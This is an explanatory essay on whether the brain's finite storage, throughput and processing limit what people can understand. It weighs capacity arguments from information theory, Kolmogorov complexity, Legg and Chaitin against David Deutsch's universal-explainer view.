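# Whether the human brain's information capacity limits what a mind can understand

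## What is being asked, and the units involved

The human brain takes in information at a limited rate, stores a limited amount of it and processes it at a limited speed. Few people dispute these limits. The disagreement is over whether they make some explanations in physics, mathematics or the study of the mind itself impossible for any person to understand, or whether those explanations would only take longer to understand.

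There are broadly three answers. One is that capacity limits understanding, because a finite store can support only a finite understanding and some things require more. Another is that limited capacity is an inconvenience, which time, paper and computers remove. Some philosophers instead think that what a mind can understand depends on which concepts its design allows it to form, so a bigger brain of the same design would fail to understand the same things.

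AskPhilosophers (2013), a website where academic philosophers answer questions from the public, carried a short exchange that covers most of this question. A reader cited the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that there are surely truths people cannot understand, just as nine-year-olds cannot understand Maxwell's equations (the laws of electricity and magnetism). The reader thought this a bad example, because nine-year-olds are clever but lack time and information. It wasn't obvious to the reader that someone who kept a nine-year-old's brain forever and went on learning would fail to understand the equations. The reader agreed that brains have limited storage and speed, but this did not seem the same as being unable to understand something. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen replied that the brain is the only organ people have for understanding things, and asked why its finite capacity for storage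 and calculation wouldn't bring a finite capacity for understanding. He added Colin McGinn's conjecture that some old problems of philosophy have solutions that humans are unable to understand.

The reader and Maitzen are both talking about a limit, though perhaps not the same one.

### A disc and what it can carry

A DVD illustrates the difference between capacity and rate. ECMA's *120 mm DVD* (2001), the technical standard for the read-only disc, gives the single-layer version a nominal capacity of 4.7 gigabytes, or about $3.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits. It also limits the rate at which a player passes video to its decoder to 10.08 million bits per second. At that rate, a full disc lasts about 62 minutes. At half that rate, the picture is coarser, but the disc lasts a little over two hours.

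So the disc's capacity limits how much film it can carry at a given quality, but not which film. Any film that is short enough fits, and a longer one can go on two discs, which the viewer changes partway through. People who think that time and added memory remove the brain's limits are relying on this feature of capacity. The physicist David Deutsch does so explicitly in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that opens the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if "capacity" means only speed and memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.

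Now suppose the disc has to carry a single enormous program, one that will not start until the whole of it is present. If the program is larger than 4.7 gigabytes it does not fit, and half of it is useless. Someone who thinks capacity is a ceiling needs at least some explanations to be like this. (Strictly, anyone can cut any file in two. What resists cutting is the use of it, and two half-programs on two discs still need some larger place in which to run together. For a person relying on notes, that larger place would have to be the brain, or else the brain and the notes would have to count as one system.)

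In another question to AskPhilosophers (2013), a reader imagined putting a software disc for Windows 8 into a computer running Windows 2000. The computer might fail to run the software because it lacks free space, or because the disc needs a different kind of technology to decode it. A bigger hard drive would solve only the first problem. Those who attribute the limit to the brain's design think human minds are like a computer that cannot decode the disc.

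The comparison is only an illustration and proves nothing about brains, which do not store their contents as files on a track. But the first two cases show that the answer depends on whether understanding a thing requires having all of it in mind at once. If it never does, splitting the thing into parts always works. The philosopher W. V. Quine took splitting to its limit in a passage that Inframethodology's *The Artifice of Babel* quotes. He started from an imaginary library of every possible book and kept shrinking the volumes until only two remained, one containing a dot and the other a dash. Repeating and alternating them is enough to spell out any truth. Quine's example correctly shows that the size of a volume does not limit what a series of volumes can express, but it leaves all the work of composing the text to whoever decides which volume comes next.

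### Bits, rates and FLOPS

Information is measured here in bits, a unit that comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon, a mathematician and engineer, defined information by counting possibilities and took the word "bit" from his colleague J. W. Tukey. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin toss. A light switch has two stable positions, so it stores one bit. A row of $N$ switches stores $N$ bits and has $2^N$ possible settings, so three switches have eight settings and twenty have just over a million. For the same reason, a good player of Twenty Questions can find one thing among a million using only yes-or-no answers. A byte is eight bits, enough to pick out one of 256 characters, and the simplest encoding of English uses one byte per letter.

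When the options are not equally likely, counting them overstates the information. Shannon's measure for the general case, which he called entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and $\log_2$ of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it. Take a person who has eight possible actions open, all equally likely. Each has probability 1/8, and $\log_2(1/8)$ is −3, so each term contributes 3/8 of a bit and the eight together come to 3 bits, the same as three switches. Now let the person be a creature of habit who takes one of the actions 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time. The entropy falls to about 0.56 bits. There are still eight possible actions, but an observer learns much less from seeing which one the person takes, because the observer could nearly always have guessed. At the extreme, when one action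 is certain, the entropy is zero.

Shannon wrote that messages often have meaning, but that their meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting them. He estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines roughly half of what a person writes. A page of random letters therefore carries more bits than a page of physics, so the number of bits in a text doesn't measure how much there is to understand in it.

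Storage capacity is the number of bits a system can hold at one time. A DVD holds $3.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports Thomas Landauer's estimate that a person memorises somewhat over $10^9$ bits in a lifetime, which would fill only a small part of the disc.

Throughput is the number of bits per second that get through a system. A home WiFi network might manage 100 million. For a person, throughput is the number of bits per second that pass from what the person perceives into what the person does or reports. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the example of a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which is less than the logarithm of the number of keys on the keyboard. The typist's throughput is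 therefore about 10 bits per second, which is also the paper's round figure for human behaviour generally. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, since that makes no difference to the task and the typist probably didn't intend it. The figure therefore depends on a decision about what counts as a distinct action.

FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer does arithmetic. One operation might be multiplying 3.7 by 0.42. A person who needs ten seconds to do that on paper works at 0.1 FLOPS. The online essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts the RTX 4090, a retail graphics card for video games, at $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPS. That person would need about 26 million years to do as many operations as the card does in one second. FLOPS is independent of storage, so a very fast processor may have very little memory.

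### The shortest description

Entropy is a property of a range of possibilities and their probabilities. A different measure applies to a single object, and it matters here because a very large object can take very little information to specify.

A million decimal digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits to write out, at about 3.3 bits per digit, while a million tosses of a fair coin take one million bits. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) points out that the digits of pi look completely random by any statistical criterion, since each digit turns up equally often, and so does each pair and each triple. Yet a program a few lines long can print them. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. For pi, that is the length of a fixed recipe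 plus the bits needed to specify how many digits to print, which is 20 bits for a million digits.

The coin tosses almost certainly have no such recipe, so in practice the shortest way to convey them is to list them. Fewer than $2^m$ programs are shorter than $m$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. Therefore, fewer than one in $2^k$ strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. With $k = 20$, the chance that a million tosses can be compressed by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

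The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. No program can work out the shortest description of every object. A compressor such as gzip gives an upper limit, but in general there is no way to tell whether a much shorter description exists. For example, a compressor that looks for repeated patterns would miss the short program that generates the digits of pi. An object can therefore have a short description that nobody has found. Grünwald and Vitányi's definition also assumes a computer with unlimited memory and ignores running time, so a short description may still need an enormous amount of memory to turn back into the object.

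### Storing, computing, predicting, understanding

"Understanding" here means being able to state an explanation, use it on new cases and say why it holds. A finite system can do several other things with information that fall short of this, and people who argue about capacity tend to confuse them with understanding.

Tides illustrate the differences between storing, computing, predicting and understanding. A printed tide table stores the times of high water, and a computer with the right formula computes them. Someone who has fished off the same beach for thirty years can predict that high water tomorrow will come about fifty minutes later than today, perhaps without knowing why. A person who understands the tides can explain the Moon's role, why most coasts get two high waters a day, and what would change if the Moon were closer.

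*Consciousness Is Finite (But I Don't Mind)* (Aaronson, 1998) quotes a reply by the physicist Roger Penrose about storing mathematics without understanding it. Penrose was responding to the suggestion that a large enough computer could hold everything that mathematicians will produce in the next thousand years, and so behave outwardly like a mathematician. He answered that one could equally well fill a computer with false theorems, or with a jumble of true and false ones. The ability in question was deciding which computer to trust, and a stored list of theorems doesn't supply it.

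Being able to compute something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observes that, with an endless notebook and endless time, a person could probably follow the rules for the Ackermann function (which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write out) as far as A(5,5) and be no nearer to understanding the result. The reader who wrote to AskPhilosophers about Nagel points out that nobody could calculate perfect play in chess before the universe ends, and that this is nothing like failing to understand chess. So anyone who claims that a limit on computing or storage also limits understanding needs to argue for it.

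### Three things "upper bound" might mean

A limit on what a person can understand might be a limit on storage capacity, which is how much the person can hold at once. Such a limit does not determine what the person stores. Someone whose memory is full of case law could have filled it with organic chemistry instead.

The limit might be on how fast a person acquires information. At 10 bits per second, without sleep, taking in every bit on one DVD would take about 119 years. People can explain a film's plot after watching it for an hour or two, so following a film doesn't require taking in all its bits. A limit on speed also limits the total amount one person can acquire in a lifetime. It doesn't limit the total for the reader's everlasting nine-year-old, and it may not for a line of people who pass on what they have learned.

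The claim might also mean that people can never understand some particular thing, however long they work at it. Only this would be an absolute limit. Maitzen distinguishes understanding a thing completely from understanding it at all. He says nobody can completely understand even his car, because there are infinitely many facts about it, beginning with its exact, unrounded mass. That is a limit of a sort, but a trivial one, because nobody thinks understanding a car requires knowing its mass to the last decimal place. The open question is whether there is anything for which people could not understand even the facts that explain it.

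A limit on how much a mind can hold does not by itself mean that there are things it cannot understand. A disc too small to hold every film may still be able to hold any one of them. The stronger conclusion also requires that some explanation is too big for a human mind even in its shortest usable form, and that the mind must hold all of it at once. A counting argument partly supports this. A memory of $N$ bits has at most $2^N$ states, as Aaronson notes, and infinitely many objects have a shortest description longer than $N$ bits. But nearly all of those objects are like the coin tosses, long and patternless, with nothing in them to explain. The counting argument does not settle whether any *explanation* has a shortest description that long.

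Aaronson warns against confusing "arbitrarily large" with "infinite". A person who keeps adding notebooks for extra memory always has a finite store, but its final size isn't fixed. If notebooks count, then showing that something is permanently out of reach requires showing that it would be too much for any store the person could go on to build, not just the one they have today.

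## The case that finite capacity limits understanding

Maitzen made the simplest version of this case when he replied to the AskPhilosophers reader that a finite brain suggests a finite capacity for understanding. He was inclined to think that there are, and perhaps must be, things humans cannot understand, but he claimed only that there *may* be things people cannot understand even in part. Besides McGinn, he cited the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who had expressed a similar idea in a 1994 article on Descartes.

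A finite capacity for understanding might only mean that each person understands finitely many things, which nobody disputes. In an online discussion of Deutsch's views, one commenter tried to close this gap by arguing that quantitative limits "amount to" qualitative ones. Only a computer with infinite memory is truly universal, meaning that it can run any program, and no human has infinite memory. So a limit on quantity becomes a limit on which theories a person can entertain at all. The commenter thought the same was true of AI systems, though perhaps with a higher limit. (Deutsch would reply that people can add memory as they need it.)

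The economist Friedrich Hayek had held a stronger view. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), quoted in the blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020), he wrote that an apparatus of classification "cannot explain anything more complex than itself", and he concluded that a mind cannot explain itself. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), a chapter on his psychology, he still allowed for what he called "explanation of the principle", presumably a general account of how a complex thing works, without the detail.

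Information theory provides the measure of complexity that Hayek's claim needs. The case is then roughly as follows. A brain that stores $C$ bits has finitely many states, and some theories take more than $C$ bits to describe, so they don't fit in it. A system that could learn every pattern up to a given complexity would have to be about that complex itself. And however much a brain can store, a person can acquire only the information that reaches them in a lifetime. The mathematics behind these claims is sound, but it is hard to show from any of them that there is an explanation nobody could understand.

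### Counting the states of a mind

If different thoughts require different states, a mind with a memory of $C$ bits can have at most $2^C$ different thoughts. For a billion bits, close to Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers over a lifetime, that number has about 300 million digits.

Aaronson extended the count from states to whole lives. Suppose that at each moment a brain can accept one of $A$ possible inputs and produce one of $B$ possible outputs, that a second contains $K$ moments, and that nobody lives longer than $T$ seconds. Then there are at most $(AB)^{KT}$ lives that anyone could live. He thought $K$ was probably below 1,000, since neurons fire at most about once a millisecond, but he used $10^{1000}$ for both $K$ and $T$ to show that the answer stays finite even on absurd assumptions. An immaterial soul would face the same limit, because the count depends only on what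 goes into the brain and what comes out. (In 2001 he added a note to the essay that he didn't know how much he agreed with it.)

In practice, people do not run out of brain states. A brain that changed state a thousand times a second for eighty years would pass through only about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ of them.

The counting argument also limits only how many things a mind can represent, not which ones. In a forum thread about whether a finite brain can have infinitely many thoughts, a poster called "god must be atheist" argued that a person can think of any number, but not of any number of numbers. This is nearly right. Any given number can be represented under some code, though each code leaves out infinitely many others. For example, a three-bit memory whose eight states stand for the numbers 0 to 7 cannot represent 8, but one of those states could stand for 8, or for a googol, in place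 of its original number.

A device does not understand general relativity just because one of its states is called "general relativity". To apply the theory to new cases, it would need enough memory to do the work, and some tasks require more memory as the material gets longer.

Suppose a device reads a row of binary digits once, from left to right, and has to decide whether the row reads the same backwards. If the row has $2k$ digits, there are $2^k$ possible first halves. However it is programmed, a device with fewer than $k$ bits of memory will be in the same state after at least two of them. If the same second half follows each, the device will give the same verdict on both rows, even when that second half matches only one of the first halves. By contrast, a device with two bits of memory can decide whether a billion-digit number is divisible by 3, because it only has to keep track of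 the remainder.

The capacity argument depends on some explanations being like a long palindrome, which a person can't check from memory without remembering many of its digits. Even if some explanations are like this, someone who could never check a billion-digit palindrome from memory can still know what a palindrome is.

### Theories that do not fit

In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (1974) proposed a way to measure the length of a theory by treating a scientist's observations as a string of bits and a theory as a program that prints the string. The best theory is the shortest such program. If the shortest program is as long as the observations, there is no theory in the proper sense, and the scientist can only show a colleague the data.

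There are $2^C - 1$ descriptions shorter than $C$ bits. For $C = 3$, the seven descriptions are the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each describes at most one theory, so of any eight different theories, at least one needs a description of three bits or more. Since there are infinitely many possible theories but only finitely many descriptions below any given length, infinitely many theories need descriptions too long for any given memory.

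This proves that such theories exist, but not that any law of nature is one of them, since most long strings are noise. One can construct a long string that does have a theory, though the example is somewhat contrived. Tossing a coin ten billion times and repeating the whole row a hundred times gives a string of a trillion bits. The shortest program that prints it is almost certainly about ten billion bits long. That program is a hundred times shorter than the string, so it counts as a theory by Chaitin's standard, and it is ten times too long for a billion-bit memory. But the only thing to understand about the string is that the row repeats, and the rest of the program is a table of coin tosses. The capacity argument requires a theory that is long because its explanation is long, and the number of bits alone does not distinguish such a theory from one that is long because it contains a table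 of data.

Fundamental physics may be a poor place to look for something too complex for a brain to hold. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supposes that a program for the entire history of the universe might take 500 bits, or however many it takes to write out the true laws of physics. The figure is a guess, and probably a low one, since 500 bits is only about sixty typed characters. A program that printed only the Earth would be far longer, because it would also have to pick out the Earth from everything else. If he is even roughly right, a brain could hold the laws many times over, but not the detail of particular places.

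Reginald Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* takes a more pessimistic view of the same mathematics and applies it to every possible mind, natural or artificial. Raye observes that almost all bit strings have no description shorter than themselves. He treats bit strings as facts, and names history, turbulence and ecology as subjects where the best anyone can do is list the data. But the facts people want to explain are not a random sample of bit strings. The equations for fluid flow, for example, fit on a line or two, and turbulence is difficult largely because their consequences are so hard to calculate.

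The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a more general objection in his review of Gary Flake's book *The Computational Beauty of Nature* for The Bactra Review. He accepts that if science aims at concise descriptions of data, and human beings contain a finite amount of information, there seem to be strong limits on science. But these limits apply to exact descriptions. Describing a row of coin tosses exactly takes about as much information as any row of that length could require, while its statistical description is very short: the tosses are independent, and heads and tails are equally likely. Shalizi thinks scientists lose little by giving up the exact description, because they have to work with statistics anyway.

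That deals with noise, but not with a subject that has a lot of structure and no short summary. In 1974 Chaitin suggested sight and language as candidates. He thought people could not program computers to see or use language as humans do, because the programs would be too long. Engineers have since got computers to do much of this by training programs on data instead of writing them by hand. The trained programs contain billions of numbers, which nobody can read as an explanation of sight or language. But nobody has shown that a shorter explanation is impossible, and the existence of long theories does not settle whether real subjects can be compressed.

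### Learning every pattern up to a given complexity

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg proved a mathematical counterpart to Hayek's remark about explaining nothing more complex than oneself. Legg's predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s from the beginning and predict the next digit. A predictor learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that, even with unlimited time, storage and data, any predictor able to learn *every* sequence with a shortest description of up to $n$ bits must itself have a shortest description of about $n$ bits or more.

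The proof takes any predictor $p$ and builds a sequence that $p$ always gets wrong. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of the one $p$ predicts from the digits before it. For example, suppose $p$ starts by predicting 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The first digit of the sequence is 1, so $p$ predicts another 1, and the next digit is 0. The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and $p$ gets every digit wrong, even though a small child would spot the pattern.

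A program for the defeating sequence $\omega$ needs only a copy of $p$ and a few lines to reverse each prediction. Writing $K$ for the length of the shortest description, $K(\omega)$ is therefore at most $K(p)$ plus a constant $c$. Now suppose $p$ can learn every sequence up to $n$ bits. It cannot learn $\omega$, so $\omega$ must be more complex than that:

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Therefore $K(p) > n - c$. Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit that the predictor rates less likely. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough, because it can run all programs up to $n$ bits long and predict the next digit using one whose output matches the digits so far.

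Each predictor might still fail on a different sequence, and anyone with a copy of $p$ could predict $\omega$ perfectly. But Legg also proved that for any $n$ there is a single sequence that *no* predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. He builds it by tallying the mistakes of every such predictor and, at each step, writing the opposite of what the one with the fewest mistakes predicts. Because there are only finitely many of these predictors, and the one with the fewest mistakes always makes another, all their tallies grow without end.

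This is probably the best result for the capacity argument. Applying it to a brain requires counting everything that affects the brain's predictions, including its wiring and its memories. If the total is $C$ bits, there are sequences that no brain of that size could ever learn to predict, even though they follow a definite rule. An endless supply of blank notebooks wouldn't help, because Legg already allowed unlimited storage.

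But a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. The shortest description of a billion coin tosses followed by endless zeros is about a billion bits long, yet a program that always predicts 0 will learn the sequence after about half a billion mistakes. This is consistent with Legg's theorem, which only rules out a simple predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Hayek's remark is therefore false if it is about prediction.

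The sequences that defeat every short predictor also take an enormous amount of computing to produce. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns any sequence whose $n$th digit some program can produce within $2^n$ steps, for all $n$ beyond some point. If a sequence defeats this predictor, any program that produces it must exceed that limit for infinitely many digits, and by the 300th digit the limit is already about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps. Nobody will ever observe such a sequence unless some natural process does a comparable amount of computing. The simple predictor is also far too slow to use, since it runs every program up to $n$ bits long for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. So for sequences that the world might actually produce, the obstacle that remains in Legg's work is the time a predictor needs, not its size.

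In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky criticises people who infer from theorems of this kind that a more complex solver can solve more. His example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. A solver that is right about every program up to $N$ bits long must be about $N$ bits long itself. But adding random bits to a solver would make it more complex without making it any better at mathematics. The theorem gives an upper limit, and Yudkowsky expects real solvers to fall far short of it. If brains are similar, capacity could limit understanding in principle, while something else keeps people far below that limit.

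### What one lifetime can take in

Even a brain with storage to spare is limited by how fast it can take in information. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second, eighty years without sleep would yield about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or two-thirds of a DVD. Nobody could learn a theory whose shortest description is longer than that, unless the brain already had enough of it at birth.

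A longer life would raise this limit, which applies only to theories and not to their consequences. Chaitin considered how a scientist might tell a colleague about every string whose shortest description is below $n$ bits. There are fewer than $2^n$ of these strings, but some are incredibly long. The scientist could send all the strings in an incredibly long message, or send $n$ bits of axioms from which the colleague could deduce them, but the deduction would take incredibly long. So a person can take in very little information and still have more to work out than any lifetime allows.

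### Why nobody can prove an example

Anyone who doubts this will probably ask for an example of an explanation that is too big for people, but another of Chaitin's theorems makes it very hard to give one. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a computer can check any proof. Chaitin proved that a formal theory with $N$ bits of axioms cannot prove, of any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than $N$ plus a constant, even though this is true of nearly all long strings.

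The proof adapts an old paradox, which Bertrand Russell attributed to a librarian, G. G. Berry. Scientific American's *The Strange Story of the Algorithm Meant to Solve Life, the Universe and Everything* gives the version "the smallest number that cannot be described in 20 words or less". That phrase describes the number in twelve words. In English this is only a puzzle, because what counts as describing a number is vague. Chaitin replaced "description" with "program", which has an exact definition.

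Suppose a theory has 1,000 bits of axioms and proves only true things about descriptions, where a description of a string is a program that prints it. A program could go through every possible proof in order of length until it found a proof that a particular string has no description of a billion bits or less, then print that string and stop. It would have to contain the axioms, the number one billion (30 bits) and a search routine, which might take another 1,000 bits. A program of about 2,030 bits would then have printed a string that no program of a billion bits or less can print. That is impossible, so no such proof exists and the program searches for ever.

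The mathematician John Baez calls this limit a complexity barrier, and his *Surprises in Logic* (2016) stresses how low it is. Legg found a similar barrier for predictors. Once $n$ exceeds some threshold, no proof can establish that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. Legg put this threshold on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of theory and programming language.

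Many subjects might have no correct account short enough for a human brain, even if no one can prove this of any of them. The lack of a proven example is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. But the theorem is equally a problem for people who believe in a ceiling. They can't expect to prove that every correct account of a particular subject, such as consciousness, is too long for a human brain. Someone may yet find a short one, as mathematicians did for the digits of pi. People can sometimes be confident without a proof. They can be confident that the results of ten billion tosses of a fair coin have no short description, for example, because they know how the coin works.

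The number of bits in a theory, $N$, is a poor guide to how much the theory can explain. Chaitin encouraged the opposite view in *Goedel's Theorem and Information* (1982), where he wrote that he would like to be able to say that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen accepts the theorem but rejects this reading of it. He imagines a theory whose axioms are an enormous list of equations of the form $n = n$. The list is nearly useless, and the single axiom that everything equals itself implies all of it. He also proved that the exact point at which a theory's proofs run out depends on how one numbers the possible programs. For any theory, some odd but legitimate numbering puts that point at zero. Chaitin's upper limit survives because its constant allows for such choices. The number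 of bits in a brain is presumably also a poor guide to what the brain can do.

Chaitin's theorem is about formal theories, and people don't seem to reason within one. They change their minds, make mistakes and adopt new axioms. Gödel believed that informal arguments could answer any mathematical question. The computer scientist Leonid Levin argues against this view in *Forbidden Information*. He proves that any extension of the standard axioms for whole numbers either leaves some $n$-bit statement unresolved or contains nearly all the information in the first $n$ digits of certain mathematically defined numbers. He then argues that creating significant information of that kind is impossible. If he is right, informal reasoning won't let people answer every question either. But his argument is about answering every question up to a given length, and people could fail to do that and still be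 able to understand every explanation.

Some facts about a complex object can still be within reach. The lecture notes *Incompressibility and Incompleteness*, by the philosopher Craig DeLancey, give the example of a number far more complex than the theory used to study it. The theory may be unable to determine how complex the number is, but it can still determine whether the number is odd or even.

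## The case that any explanation can be understood with enough time and memory

Counting arguments are based on how much fits into a brain of a fixed size, but David Deutsch thinks the size hardly matters. In his view, people can already do every kind of thinking that any other being could do, though slowly and with a lot of paper, so a bigger brain would not understand anything that people never could.

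He made this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* and went through it in more detail with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022). It begins with hardware:

1. The brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. So the only hardware limits on what a person can think are speed and memory.
3. People can add to both, up to the level of any other being in the universe.
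4. If some concept needed special hardware, that hardware would itself be a computer of some kind, and people could build a device to do its job.

If all four steps are right, people can run any program that an alien or an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work) could run. To reach a conclusion about understanding, Deutsch needs a fifth step about software, which is that the program human brains actually run can create and understand any explanation that exists to be found. He calls a being with such a program a universal explainer. The first four steps are fairly secure, but the fifth is a conjecture.

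### What makes a computer universal

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, traces the idea back to the mathematician David Hilbert, who asked whether an automatic procedure could settle the truth of every mathematical statement. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that none could. To prove this about every possible procedure, they first had to define what a procedure is. Turing's definition was an imaginary machine, and he defended it by arguing that the machine could take the same steps a mathematician takes with pencil and paper.

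A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of symbol read and current state, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Most Turing machines do one job, but Turing found that a single machine can do the job of any other if someone writes the other machine's table on its tape as a program.

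A computer needs only a few simple operations to be universal. Consider a machine with a few registers, each holding a whole number. It can add one to a register, subtract one, or jump to a different instruction if a register holds zero. It has no instruction for addition, so to add 5 to 7 it subtracts one from the register holding 5 and adds one to the register holding 7, and repeats this until the first register holds zero. To multiply, it repeats the addition. If its registers can hold numbers of any size, this machine can calculate anything that a supercomputer can, though it may take extremely long. A multiplication circuit would make it faster but wouldn't let it compute anything new.

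Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, made the same point about computers in general. Adding hardware soon stops enlarging the set of functions a computer can compute, as long as its memory is in effect unlimited. That set still excludes nearly all functions on the whole numbers, including the one that would solve the halting problem, so a computer that can run any program still can't solve every problem.

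Anyone who can count can work the three-instruction machine by hand, which is why the first step is so hard to deny.

### Why the argument needs physics

People can run any program, but this doesn't show that every mind runs one. An alien's brain might use some physical process that no program can reproduce, and then no amount of calculation would let a person follow its thoughts.

In a 1985 paper, Deutsch proposed a principle that would rule this out. It is now often called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and Nielsen's short version is that a universal computing device can simulate every physical process. Deutsch's own version is stricter. It requires that a universal computer, given the right program, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could really exist, producing the same results with the same probabilities in every possible experiment. Turing's machine can't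 do this for a classical system, because such a system has a continuous range of states and a finite tape can't specify all of them. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. His quantum computer can do some tasks faster than Turing's machine, but it computes the same functions on the whole numbers.

The principle is a claim about nature, and Deutsch stressed that logic alone doesn't guarantee it. Calculators work because the laws of physics happen to permit devices that add and multiply. He saw no paradox in a physical theory that allows a device to solve the halting problem. If such a device wrongly classified a program as one that never stops, an ordinary computer could reveal the error by running the program until it stopped.

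Deutsch has sometimes said that he proved the principle, as quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. He was more careful in an interview with Naval Ravikant, *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), where he said he had proved that *if* quantum theory is true, then Turing's conjecture is true in physics. Nearly twenty years after the 1985 paper, Nielsen thought that nobody had settled whether the principle holds in the standard model of particle physics or in general relativity. He treated the principle much as physicists treat the conservation of energy, expecting any reasonable theory to obey it.

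This gap probably matters little for brains. They are warm, wet and made of ordinary atoms, so it would be surprising if they depended on undiscovered physics, though Penrose has long suspected that they do.

### Adding speed, memory and missing parts

The third step relies on people's being able to use whatever technology their rivals use. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, Deutsch told Patel, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to make their own thinking just as fast. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, had used the same reasoning against the fear that AGIs might one day be to humans as humans are to insects. (Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was belongs to the same line of thought.)

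Patel objected that people can't expand their speed and memory easily or without limit. A related objection is that a brain has finite memory and so isn't a full Turing machine. That is true, as it is of every laptop, but a Turing machine doesn't need an infinite tape at the start. In Deutsch's quantum version, too, only a finite part of the memory is ever in use, and each step involves only the processor and a finite part of the memory. The processor never has to grow. A person who can fetch another notebook whenever the last one is full is in the same position, as long as there is more paper.

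A defender of Deutsch who posts on LessWrong as alanf concludes that if people ever learn to write AGIs, memory and processor speed won't limit what people can understand. He asks what else could limit it.

Deutsch used the example of love to answer the objection that some beings may have a part of the brain for a concept humans cannot form, which extra memory could not replace. Suppose someone is born without whatever part of the brain produces love. In other people, that part is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals passed through neurons and by changing concentrations of chemicals. An artificial device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job, so a person fitted with it could feel love.

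This seems right but incomplete. If the missing part is a physical system, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle implies that some program can reproduce what it does. But whoever builds the device has to know what the missing part computes. They could copy the part needed for love from plenty of complete brains, but they would have nothing to copy for a concept no human has ever had unless the aliens cooperated, and people might never notice that anything was missing.

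*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post about Deutsch, objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence and so wouldn't show that *human* minds are universal. The objection succeeds if the question is what an unaided brain of the present design can understand, but Deutsch is entitled to count augmented minds if the question is what people could ever come to understand.

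Deutsch puts very little weight on capacity. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons to transfer the program from a human mind. The ape has far less memory, but people don't use all of theirs at once. He pointed out that while talking to Patel, he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano. He thought the project would be highly immoral, since it would put a person into deficient hardware. He also told Ravikant that an AGI could probably run on the computer he already owned, if he knew how to write the program.

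### From running any program to creating any explanation

A laptop is a universal computer, but it only runs the programs people give it and doesn't create explanations. Deutsch agrees, and in 2019 he repeated an old joke that a computer is a Totally Obedient Moron with no idea what it is doing or why. So besides universal hardware, the human brain must contain a program that creates explanations, and Deutsch's conclusion holds only if that program can create every explanation.

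Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating an explanation as a guess about how the world is, from which the thing to be explained follows. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* adds that a good explanation is hard to change without losing its power to explain. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld would work just as well with a different goddess. The explanation that winter comes from the tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to change, because the tilt also accounts for why Australia has summer in January.

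People find such explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks even learning works this way. A pupil has to guess what the teacher means and then correct the guess, because the pupil can't copy an idea out of the teacher's head. On this view, understanding an explanation takes the same ability as creating one, so a person who couldn't create an explanation even with help couldn't understand it either.

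Deutsch contrasts this process with evolution, in which mutations serve as guesses. Evolution can reach a new design only through small changes that each leave a living organism. It could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because a species gains nothing from having a small part of one, and impacts come millions of years apart. An engineer can propose a new tailplane in a sentence, even though an aeroplane halfway between the old and new designs might not fly. Deutsch told Ravikant that this ability is what being universal means: "We can get to any idea."

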